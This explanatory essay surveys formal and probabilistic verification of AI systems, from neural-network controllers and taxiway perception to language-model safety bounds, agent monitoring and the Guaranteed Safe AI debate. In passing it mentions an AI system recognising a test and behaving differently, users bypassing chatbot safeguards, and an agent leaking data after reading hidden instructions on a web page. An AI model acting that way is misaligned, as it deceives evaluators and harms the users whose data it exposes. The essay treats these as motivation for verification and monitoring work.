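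### Shields that learn about their surroundings

The stoplight car's shield is unsafe if a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 metres per second squared to 4. A designer could assume 4 from the start, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with shields that allow more actions as they gather measurements.

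In one example, a train has to stop before a given point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The safety proof treats the bounds on these numbers as symbols, so it is valid for whatever bounds the shield later finds. Suppose full braking is a command of −1 metre per second squared, and the shield's bounds are at least 0.6 for θ and at most 0.1 for φ. The guaranteed braking is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 metres per second squared, so a train at 30 metres per second needs up to 900 metres to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 529 metres.

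The shield estimates the bounds statistically. If the train's measured acceleration is 0.02 at a command of 0 and −0.93 at a command of −1, subtracting the second from the first cancels φ and gives an estimate of 0.95 for θ. Each measurement has random noise, so the shield combines many of them into a bound that is correct with a chosen probability. A user must prove that each rule for updating the bounds is valid, and tighter bounds must never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

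The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on assumptions about the noise and the form of the unknown relationship. For example, if the brakes fade as they heat up, θ is not constant, and measurements with cold brakes may overstate it. The method can also describe some quantities that vary. In another example, the slope of the track changes with position at a rate with a known limit, so each measurement also bounds the slope nearby.

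### Where envelopes come from

Proving safety in advance and correcting actions at run time both require a verified envelope, which often takes expert work to find. *CESAR* (2023) describes a tool that derives the conditions under which each action is safe. For a train, the tool always allows braking and works out how far away the stopping point must be for the train to be allowed to accelerate. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a control strategy and its assumptions in words, to be translated later into formal constraints. If a theorem prover checks the result, a bad proposal need not endanger anyone.

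Reachability tools can also compute envelopes for systems with many variables, but the results are unproven because rounding errors and bugs can make them wrong. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use a fast reachability tool to compute the envelope and KeYmaera X to check it. The envelope comes with a set of states, S. From every state in S, each action the envelope permits must keep the system safe for one control period and return it to S at the end. Hellwig and colleagues derive a dL rule that uses these two conditions to prove that the system stays safe for unlimited time.

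The hard part is proving that one zonotope lies inside another, because this leads to formulas too large for KeYmaera X's general procedure. Numerical software therefore searches for a short witness that is easy to check. In the lane example from the previous section, the car starts anywhere in x = ε₁, with ε₁ between −1 and 1, and after one period it is at

ε₁/2 + (ε₃ − ε₂)/8.

The weights 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 are a witness that the new position is always within the starting set, because they add up to 3/4. KeYmaera X only has to check this sum, so the proof doesn't depend on the software that found the weights being correct. This verifies an envelope rather than a controller, so a network still needs a proof that it stays inside the envelope or a monitor that keeps it there.

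### Proof in advance or correction at run time

A proof in advance lets a network operate without a monitor, which helps when there is no obvious fallback action. Attempting the proof can also show designers where a network fails. In the cruise-control study, they used these faults for further training. After retraining, only the network check has to be repeated. But the network must choose a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant, and ordinary training rarely achieves this. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. Size is another limit, since the largest networks they verified had 270 ReLUs.

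Correction at run time works with networks of any size, even faulty ones. It is the more practical choice for most of the controllers in these studies, because they failed verification. But frequent corrections can make a system perform poorly, and the monitor needs accurate measurements of the state. If a sensor reports 67 metres when the true distance is 64, the monitor will approve the faulty network's decision to accelerate while travelling at 25 metres per second.

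A proof made in advance also assumes that the inputs are accurate and, usually, that the network's arithmetic is exact. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, point out that existing dL guarantees for networks ignore rounding errors. They model the problem as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs the sensors, computation and actuators within given limits. A controller passes only if it stays safe under every such disturbance.

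The two approaches can also be combined. If verification finds every region where a network may act unsafely, the designer can install a fallback there and let the network act alone elsewhere. The retrained cruise controller would need its emergency brake only at gaps below 0.08. The collision-avoidance networks would need fallbacks in thousands of regions, so it would be simpler to use a monitor that evaluates the envelope's formula at every decision.

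## What can be proved about a neural network when its inputs follow a probability distribution?

A proof that a controller always stays inside its envelope covers every input in a set, however unlikely. Wing's form D, M ⊨ P also specifies the data D, so the property P can instead concern how often the model M fails. Traditional proofs range over all input values, but Wing suggests that for a model in real use, P should range over probability distributions. Engineers build a model only for the distributions that occur in the real world, so they have to specify a class of distributions for P to cover, rather than all of them. In Wing's example, a recruiting tool should be fair to future populations of applicants as well as to the one in its training data.

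A single neuron illustrates the difference between a claim about every input and a claim about a random input. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) must not exceed 1. The claim "no input fails" is false, because x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives an output of 3. The output exceeds 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2. This sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the failure probability is about 0.079, and the claim "a random input fails with probability at most 0.08" is true.

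The failure probability depends on D. If the mean of x₁ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the probability can be as high as 0.144. If the two inputs are always equal, it is 0.159, although each input on its own has the same distribution as before.

Requiring that no input in a set fails is right when an attacker may choose the input. Wing gives the example of graffiti that makes a classifier misread a stop sign. A failure probability of one in a million gives no protection against an attacker who can search for the bad input. Requiring that no input fails is also safer when the distribution is unknown. A probabilistic requirement is right when noise has no upper limit, as with the neuron, or when the property itself concerns rates, as fairness does. The failure probability has to be very small if the network makes decisions often. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and fails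 with probability 10⁻⁶ each time will fail about once every 28 hours.

### Why the exact probability is hard to compute

For each pattern of active units in a ReLU network, the failing inputs form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The exact failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of these polytopes. There can be exponentially many polytopes, and the probability of even one is hard to compute when the input has many dimensions.

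Deciding whether a neural network has a bad input is NP-complete, and computing the probability of a bad input also involves counting. If a network encodes a logical formula and its n inputs are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the probability that it outputs "true" is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. For a formula with 20 variables and three solutions, that is 3/1,048,576. If "true" is the bad output, one solution is enough to show that a bad input exists, but computing the exact probability requires counting all three. Such counting problems form the class #P, which is probably harder than NP. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cites a proof by Marzari and colleagues that computing this probability is #P-complete for uniformly distributed inputs.

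### Closing in from both sides

Boetius and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by dividing the input space into boxes. For each box, their tool bounds the network's output using bound propagation, which closed-loop tools also use. If the bounds prove that every input in the box fails, the tool adds the box's probability to a failure total. If they prove that every input is safe, it adds the probability to a safety total. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process on the smaller boxes, starting with the most probable ones. The true failure probability lies between the failure total and 1 minus the safety total.

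For the neuron, we can cut both inputs at 1. If neither input is above 1, their sum is at most 2, so this box is safe, and its probability is 0.708. If both are above 1, every input fails, with probability 0.025. The other two boxes are undecided, so the failure probability lies between 0.025 and 0.292. Cutting the undecided boxes again, at 2 for the larger input and 0 for the smaller one, narrows the range to between 0.041 and 0.156. Some boxes always straddle the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, but their total probability shrinks towards zero as we keep cutting.

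The probability of each box is easy to compute because the inputs are independent, so it is a product with one factor per input. If normally distributed inputs are correlated, the tool expresses them as linear combinations of independent ones and adds this step to the network as a new first layer. Boetius and colleagues prove that the method eventually reaches an answer unless the true value equals the required threshold or inputs fall on the boundary with positive probability.

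The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. For one network with uniformly distributed inputs, the method proved that the failure rate was between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds of computation, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour, on a desktop computer without a graphics card. An exact method needed almost nine hours on a more powerful computer to find the true rate of 1.43%. A sampling tool took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61%, which is looser than the ten-second bound and holds with only 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

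Li and colleagues choose the cuts more carefully, by running the network on random inputs and favouring those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. Their tool then fits a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is x₁ above 1.3?", which divides the input space into boxes along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The samples only determine where to cut, and bound propagation still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so a poor sample can slow the analysis but cannot produce a false result.

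The table compares this tool with ProbStar, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks, on normally distributed inputs. The gap is the upper bound on the probability of safety minus the lower bound, in percentage points.

| Networks | Inputs | ReLUs | Gap, regression trees | Time | Gap, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | 300 | 1.5 to 7.6 | 47 to 386 s | 4.6 to 12.0 | 145 to 747 s |
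| Rocket lander, two networks | 9 | 100 | 8 to 65 | 13 to 34 s | 36 to 83 | 117 to 225 s |

The new tool ran on a graphics card and ProbStar on ordinary processors, but the new tool was also faster on every network without parallel computing. But a smaller gap between bounds isn't always more useful. ProbStar proved a higher minimum failure rate on eight of the nine ACAS Xu networks. For one of them, it proved that at least 0.28% of inputs fail, while the new tool's bounds did not rule out a failure rate of zero.

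The rocket lander's network has wider gaps even though it is smaller. It has more inputs, and in this test both tools ignored regions with a probability below 0.001. A gap of 65 percentage points means at least 650 such regions remained undecided.

Li and colleagues also report that simple branch and bound, which always halves a box's longest side, did not finish on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks within two hours. The tool by Boetius and colleagues instead chooses which side to cut by estimating how much each cut would improve the bounds, so this result doesn't show that Li and colleagues' tool beats it.

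### Splitting on neurons

Boxes are impractical for images, because a 28 × 28-pixel image has 784 inputs and halving the range of each one gives about 10²³⁶ boxes. Wang and Tsiotras's *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits on the sign of a ReLU's input, as α,β-CROWN does. In the small network from the first section, y = max{0, x} − 2·max{0, x − 1}, with x uniform between 0 and 2, splitting on the second unit separates the two straight pieces. Each piece contributes 1/4 to the probability that y exceeds 0.5, so one split gives the exact answer of 1/2. A ReLU network has finitely many units to split on, and Wang and Tsiotras prove that *BaB-prob* is sound and complete.

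But the resulting pieces are again polytopes, and their probabilities are slow to compute. Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by random sampling in the experiments. Their verdicts are therefore statistical, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, and the soundness theorem does not cover the program as they ran it.

In most of their tests, an image classifier had to keep its answer with at least 95% probability under normally distributed image noise. The table shows how often each approach reached a verdict, positive or negative, within two minutes. The last column gives the result for the better of two versions.

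| Network | Inputs | Splitting inputs (Boetius and colleagues) | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 33% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| Small colour images, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

Splitting inputs works better for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and splitting neurons works much better for images. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to tighten the bounds on the units inside the network, so the bounds hold only with a chosen confidence. The method is meant for competition problems that ordinary verifiers fail to resolve.

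### Fairness as a probability

FairSquare (Albarghouthi et al., 2017) introduced the probabilistic approach to verifying fairness. Wing cites it in the later version of her article. A common fairness requirement is demographic parity, which usually means that the rate of favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group must be at least 80% of the rate for the advantaged group.

A verifier bounds both rates and then their ratio. Suppose it shows that a hiring network accepts between 30% and 34% of the disadvantaged group and between 35% and 40% of the advantaged group. The ratio then lies between 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 0.34/0.35 = 0.97, which doesn't settle whether the network meets the requirement. If more splitting narrows the bounds to 31–32% and 36–37%, the ratio is at least 0.31/0.37 = 0.84, which proves that the network meets the requirement.

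FairSquare's original test networks had only one or two hidden units. On the problems that both tools solved, Boetius and colleagues' tool took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. They built a harder test from US census data, with networks of ten units that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Their tool verified demographic parity between the sexes in under half an hour for up to seven input variables, but took more than an hour for eight, whose values have 2.4 billion possible combinations. With four variables, even networks of 10,000 units took about as long to verify as small ones. However, the larger networks predicted income no better, so they may have learned equally simple rules.

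Another definition of fairness, which doesn't involve a probability distribution, requires a network to give the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. A network that never receives the attribute automatically satisfies this definition, but it can still discriminate through other inputs, such as occupation.

A proof of demographic parity is valid only for the population that D describes. Suppose a network accepts exactly those applicants who have at least five years of experience. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other have that much, the ratio of their acceptance rates is 0.8 and the network passes. In a town where the figures are 30% and 50%, the ratio is 0.6 and the same network fails.

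### Random weights

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are random too. Suppose y = wx, where w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and y must not exceed 1.2. The output is safe for every x exactly when w is at most 1.2, which has probability 0.977. Verifiers can bound the probability that a network's weights are safe for every input by finding boxes of such weights and adding up the boxes' probabilities.

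Boetius and colleagues exclude Bayesian neural networks because networks usually have far more weights than inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs but about 13,300 weights and constants. If these were independent and normally distributed, a box that kept each within two standard deviations of its mean would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁹. A box containing half of the total probability would have to allow each just over four standard deviations, and bounds on the output over a box that large are likely to be very loose.

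### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses probability to prove a claim about all inputs in a set. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most frequent label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard certificate in 2019. If the noise on each pixel is normal with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p under this noise, then no change to the image smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change which label wins. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

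The formula follows from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from all the others. If p = 0.9, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, and the winning label keeps its majority until the image reaches it. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is therefore 0.64. For an image of 784 pixels, each scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could change every pixel by about 0.02 and stay within that distance.

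The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original network may still misclassify an image within this distance. It is also statistical, because p is estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%, so about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the certified distance to about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ.

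### A camera on the taxiway

The input distribution D is hard to write down for camera images, because nobody knows the probability of each possible picture under every kind of light and weather. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in a study of TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline.

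Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They group distances and headings into a few classes and run TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions. For the three heading classes, the results were:

| True class | Images | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
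| 2 | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The size of this table does not depend on the size of the network. Combining the table with simple discrete models of the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a finite Markov chain. The model checker PRISM can then compute the probabilities of two failures, written in PCTL: that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centreline, and that it ever turns more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

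The measured rates are only estimates. TaxiNet mistook none of the 2,101 images of class 1 for class 2, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use a tool that converts the counts in the table into a confidence interval for the final failure probability.

A guard checks each image against rules extracted from the network, and 82.1% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of three, the model gives a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%, that an attempt to read the camera ends in a stop. This calculation treats repeated images as independent, but if glare makes one image fail, another taken a moment later will probably fail too.

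The model also assumes that errors in distance and heading are independent of each other. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives PRISM code for TaxiNet in which the network recognises distance class 2 with probability 60.2% and heading class 2 with probability 51.6%. If the errors are independent, both estimates are correct 31.1% of the time. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 11.8%, if the two errors never occur on the same image, to 51.6%, if every image with a distance error also has a heading error. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table for both quantities would be more precise.

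A joint table would not remove the assumptions that errors are independent of each other and that the error rates never change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all trips are in the dark, the average error rate is 27.4%, and a model that uses only this rate gives a 2.1% probability of three errors in a row. With separate rates for bright and dark trips, the probability is 4.9%. For ten errors in a row, the single-rate model understates the probability by a factor of about 90.

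Watson and colleagues therefore measure a separate table for each condition and divide a trip into scenarios, such as 20 steps in bright light followed by 10 in the dark. They summarise each scenario as a matrix that gives the probability of failure and of each final position, and combine scenarios by multiplying the matrices. They also give rules that bound the failure probability when the order and number of scenarios are unknown. Within a scenario, they still assume that errors at successive steps are independent once the aircraft's position is known. This assumption would fail if a worn stretch of centreline caused the network to make errors on ten successive images.

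Simulating the whole loop, including the network, preserves such links between images as far as the simulator reproduces them. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test in which an aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and must have at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of it after 100 metres. Random noise disturbs every pixel. The test took two hours, and its 381 runs were enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 99.9% confidence. The aircraft did not meet the requirement.

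## How far do these guarantees reach beyond controllers, and what do they assume?

The proofs in the earlier sections are theorems about mathematical models. They apply to a real car or aircraft only under three assumptions:

- The model covers everything the physical system can do that affects safety.
- The formal property states what people actually want from the system.
- The installed software and hardware behave like the controller in the proof.

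If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but the system may be unsafe. For example, the property "the car never passes the stoplight" does not cover a lorry that runs into the car from behind when it brakes. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives an example from spaceflight. Engineers used the tool PropCheck to verify the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their result ruled out failures caused by software bugs, but it did not cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software errors account for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

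### Slightly weak brakes

Even a small modelling error can void a proof's guarantee. The proof for the braking car assumes that its brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared. If they deliver only 4.8, 4% less, the car can run the light. When the car is 42.8 metres from the light and moving at 20 metres per second, the verified controller lets it accelerate for a tenth of a second. The car is then 40.8 metres away and moving at 20.2 metres per second. The assumed brakes would stop it at the light, but the weaker ones need 42.5 metres, so it passes the light at about 4 metres per second.

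The effect is large because constant braking reduces v², not v, by the same amount each metre. If the brakes are 4% too weak, the car reaches the light with 4% of its initial v², and so with a fifth of its initial speed, since √0.04 = 0.2. If they were 1% too weak, it would reach the light at a tenth of its initial speed.

One remedy is to prove safety for every value in a range, called an uncertainty set. If the lowest braking power in the range is 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate only if the light is at least 53 metres away. This proof does not hold on ice, where the brakes may deliver only 1 metre per second squared. Interval MDPs apply the same idea to transition probabilities.

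Another remedy is to check the model while the car is running. In a tenth of a second of full braking, the speed should fall by 0.5 metres per second, but with the weak brakes it falls by 0.48. A speedometer accurate to 0.05 metres per second cannot detect this difference. After a full second the difference is 0.2, which is large enough for the monitor to raise an alarm, but the car is already braking as hard as it can. The check therefore helps only if the car tests its brakes earlier or has another way to stop.

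Engineers also add fixed safety margins. The 4% error adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance at 20 metres per second and 3.8 metres at 30 metres per second, so a two-metre margin would cover it only at the lower speed.

### Replies from a language model

Text generation is a Markov chain whose state is the text so far. It is easier to model than a car in one respect, because the network computes the exact probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The difficulty is the number of states, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens.

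*BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. This is possible because the probability of any particular reply is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a verifier has examined harmless replies with a total probability of 0.90 and replies that reveal a private address with a total of 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is undecided, so the probability of a violation lies between 0.04 and 0.10.

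To make claims about many prompts, *BEAVER* samples them at random from a set that pairs ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. In a privacy test, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in this set were risky for each of five models. This result applies to the models themselves, but only on prompts from that set.

Harmful replies are often so rare that random sampling finds none, which gives a lower bound of zero on their probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers generation towards harmful replies and derives a rigorous lower bound for the original model. A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce harmful replies, but certifying safety requires a low upper bound, which is hard to get from samples. If 10,000 sampled replies are all harmless, the failure rate is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence.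 At that rate, a service that answers a million such prompts a day could still produce about 300 harmful replies daily.

*Lumos* (2025) states requirements for a distribution of prompts, such as "for prompts designed to elicit harm, the response is safe with probability at least 0.99". To check a requirement, it draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes a confidence interval. If every response is safe, 368 prompts are enough to support the 0.99 bound at 95% confidence. The guarantee applies to the real system and needs no model of its inner workings. But an attacker can choose a prompt that the distribution almost never produces.

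*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to the detection of harmful prompts, to defend it against attackers. The certificate guarantees that detection survives any change to a limited number of tokens, or any added ending of limited length. Certification requires a million noisy samples per prompt, and the full set of tests on 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics cards. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, so if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 certificates is wrong could be 40%.

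Developers also use language models as judges that label other models' replies as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often such a judge is wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that an estimate is close to the truth with high confidence. The bound covers a class of judges at once, so a developer may choose one after seeing the test data, but judges with longer descriptions need more data. In the simplest bound of this kind, a judge that takes k bits to describe and makes no mistakes on n examples has an error rate of at most (k ln 2 + ln 20)/n, with 95% confidence. For k = 1,000 and n = 100,000, this is 0.7%.

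A judge's certificate no longer holds if the developer changes the judged model's weights, system prompt or decoding procedure, or if users start to send different prompts. This is a serious limitation for commercial models, which developers update often.

### Agents that act

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a file system or a web browser. Its actions change its surroundings, so a verifier again needs a model of those surroundings.

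*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from an MDP written for the model checker PRISM. The tool describes each state to the language model in words, records the action it chooses, and explores only the states that action can reach. It can then check the resulting finite model against PCTL formulas. A task with as many states as the full orchard game could need about 22,500 prompts. The decisions come from the real language model, but the environment is hand-written. The method also requires the agent to always choose the same action in the same state, so it excludes tasks that require memory of earlier events. In the tests, the language models performed worse than older methods such as deep reinforcement learning.

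Other tools learn the model from the agent's runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard, which uses a Markov chain with PAC bounds, and AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent operates. None of the studies in the survey's main collection applies PRISM-style PCTL checking to LLM agents' plans. The survey recommends trying this with requirements such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01".

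A guarantee from a learned chain applies to an abstraction of the system, which may leave out information that affects the result. Suppose one of the chain's states is "about to send an e-mail". In 1% of the recorded runs, the agent has already read a web page with hidden malicious instructions, and in half of those it leaks data. The chain gives a leak probability of 0.5% in that state, but for an agent that has read such a page the probability is 50%. More recorded runs would not correct this, because the chain's states don't include what the agent has read.

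*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks an agent's actions as it runs instead of predicting them. Engineers write the policy in Datalog, a simple logic language for rules, and the facts in these rules may be uncertain. For example, a policy might forbid sending personal data outside the company. One detector gives a 10% probability that a document contains personal data, and another gives a 10% probability that the address is external. If these events are independent, the probability of a violation is 1%. If the documents with personal data are exactly those with external addresses, it is 10%. The method uses the highest probability compatible with the detectors' figures as its bound, so it doesn't need to assume independence. But the bound may be far too low if those figures are wrong, for example if a detector gives 1% where the true probability is 10%.

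### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework for extending formal guarantees to advanced AI in general. It has three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches a valid bound with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, overestimate the range of possible effects.

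Wing is one of the 17 co-authors, and the paper lists her *Trustworthy AI* among the central examples of the approach. Another is the verified AI programme of Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, which addresses how engineers could obtain the specification and the model. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so they start with a requirement for the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, and derive what the camera's network has to get right. A car that needs 43 metres to react and stop must recognise an obstacle at that distance, but an error at 100 metres may be harmless. They model the surroundings with probabilities where data support them and with nondeterminism elsewhere. They also look for algorithms that find the assumptions under which a system is safe, so that a monitor can check those assumptions during operation.

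Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced this to less than 0.4%. This is evidence that better theory helps, but engineers know the loads on a bridge much better than anyone knows what people will do with a chatbot's answers.

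They also overstate what testing can establish in one example, where they suggest that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. It takes about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

### Can anyone build the world model?

Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also objects that such proposals would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

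A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proposals address a narrower question, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. A synthesiser could screen for these by comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no simulation of a body, but it might still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything the real system might do. For example, a model can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value, just as one can assume a minimum level of braking for a car. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, adds that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can limit the probability of harm.

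These replies work when engineers can find bounds that are true and narrow. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that if a model lets other drivers do anything, an accident is always possible, so the verifier can prove nothing. The seven-variable building in the 2025 competition had the same problem on a small scale, since its bounds were sound but almost as wide as possible. Nobody has proposed a narrow bound on people's reactions to text. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how one would soundly model human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another comment calls the claim that such useful approximations are feasible "risible".

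The post also proposes runtime monitors and short periods of operation. If observations depart from the model, a simpler backup system takes over, so the verifier only has to show that the backup can recover from any state the AI reaches in the next few steps. Every guarantee depends on its model, and a monitor tests that model. The critic who objects to the approximations therefore makes a weak objection in replying that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A harder problem is that no backup can undo some actions, such as sending a message that someone has already read.

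### Can anyone write the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. Dickson gives misinformation as a counterexample. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so no test of the picture alone can decide whether it is misinformation. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry start from a requirement for the whole system, which helps with a car because everyone agrees that it should not hit anything. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable requirement, although narrow rules such as "authenticate before accessing data" are easy to state.

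Better proof search does not solve this problem. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that as verification scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. She also treats as an open problem another of Dickson's objections, that a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a published proof is about the system that is answering. She suggests that cryptographic proofs and secure hardware could help, but would need further work.

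*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that is assumed to be safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human capability. The theorem does not rule out Guaranteed Safe AI, which allows a small probability of failure and does not require a system to match humans at every task.

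### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only this way. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

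ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it cancelled the machine learning part because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon appear anyway. The £18 million for that part went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications but let the first-phase projects finish. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

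The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects with £22 million in funding, which will test whether AI can help to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Modelling is much easier here, because a program is already a formal object. There is also good evidence that the approach works. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was that the work of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software, and AI may reduce that work.

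Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly accept this use of verification. Dickson recommends verifying the code of AI systems, and Hatfield-Dodds supports developing verified software but does not consider it a substitute for AI safety research. The new projects therefore do not test the disputed claim that researchers can build adequate world models and specifications for open-ended tasks. The change of plan does not refute that claim either, because the reason ARIA gave was the speed of AI progress, not a failure to build such models.

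Research on the broader question continues in the programme's theory projects, where ARIA is funding work on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic and the formal certification of AI agents. Ammann's plan still lists power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as later goals.

The cybersecurity work also checks the assumptions behind each proof. ARIA requires teams to state which attacks their proofs cover, and a separate team then attacks every verified system. A successful attack on a correctly verified component would expose a gap in the model, the specification or the implementation.
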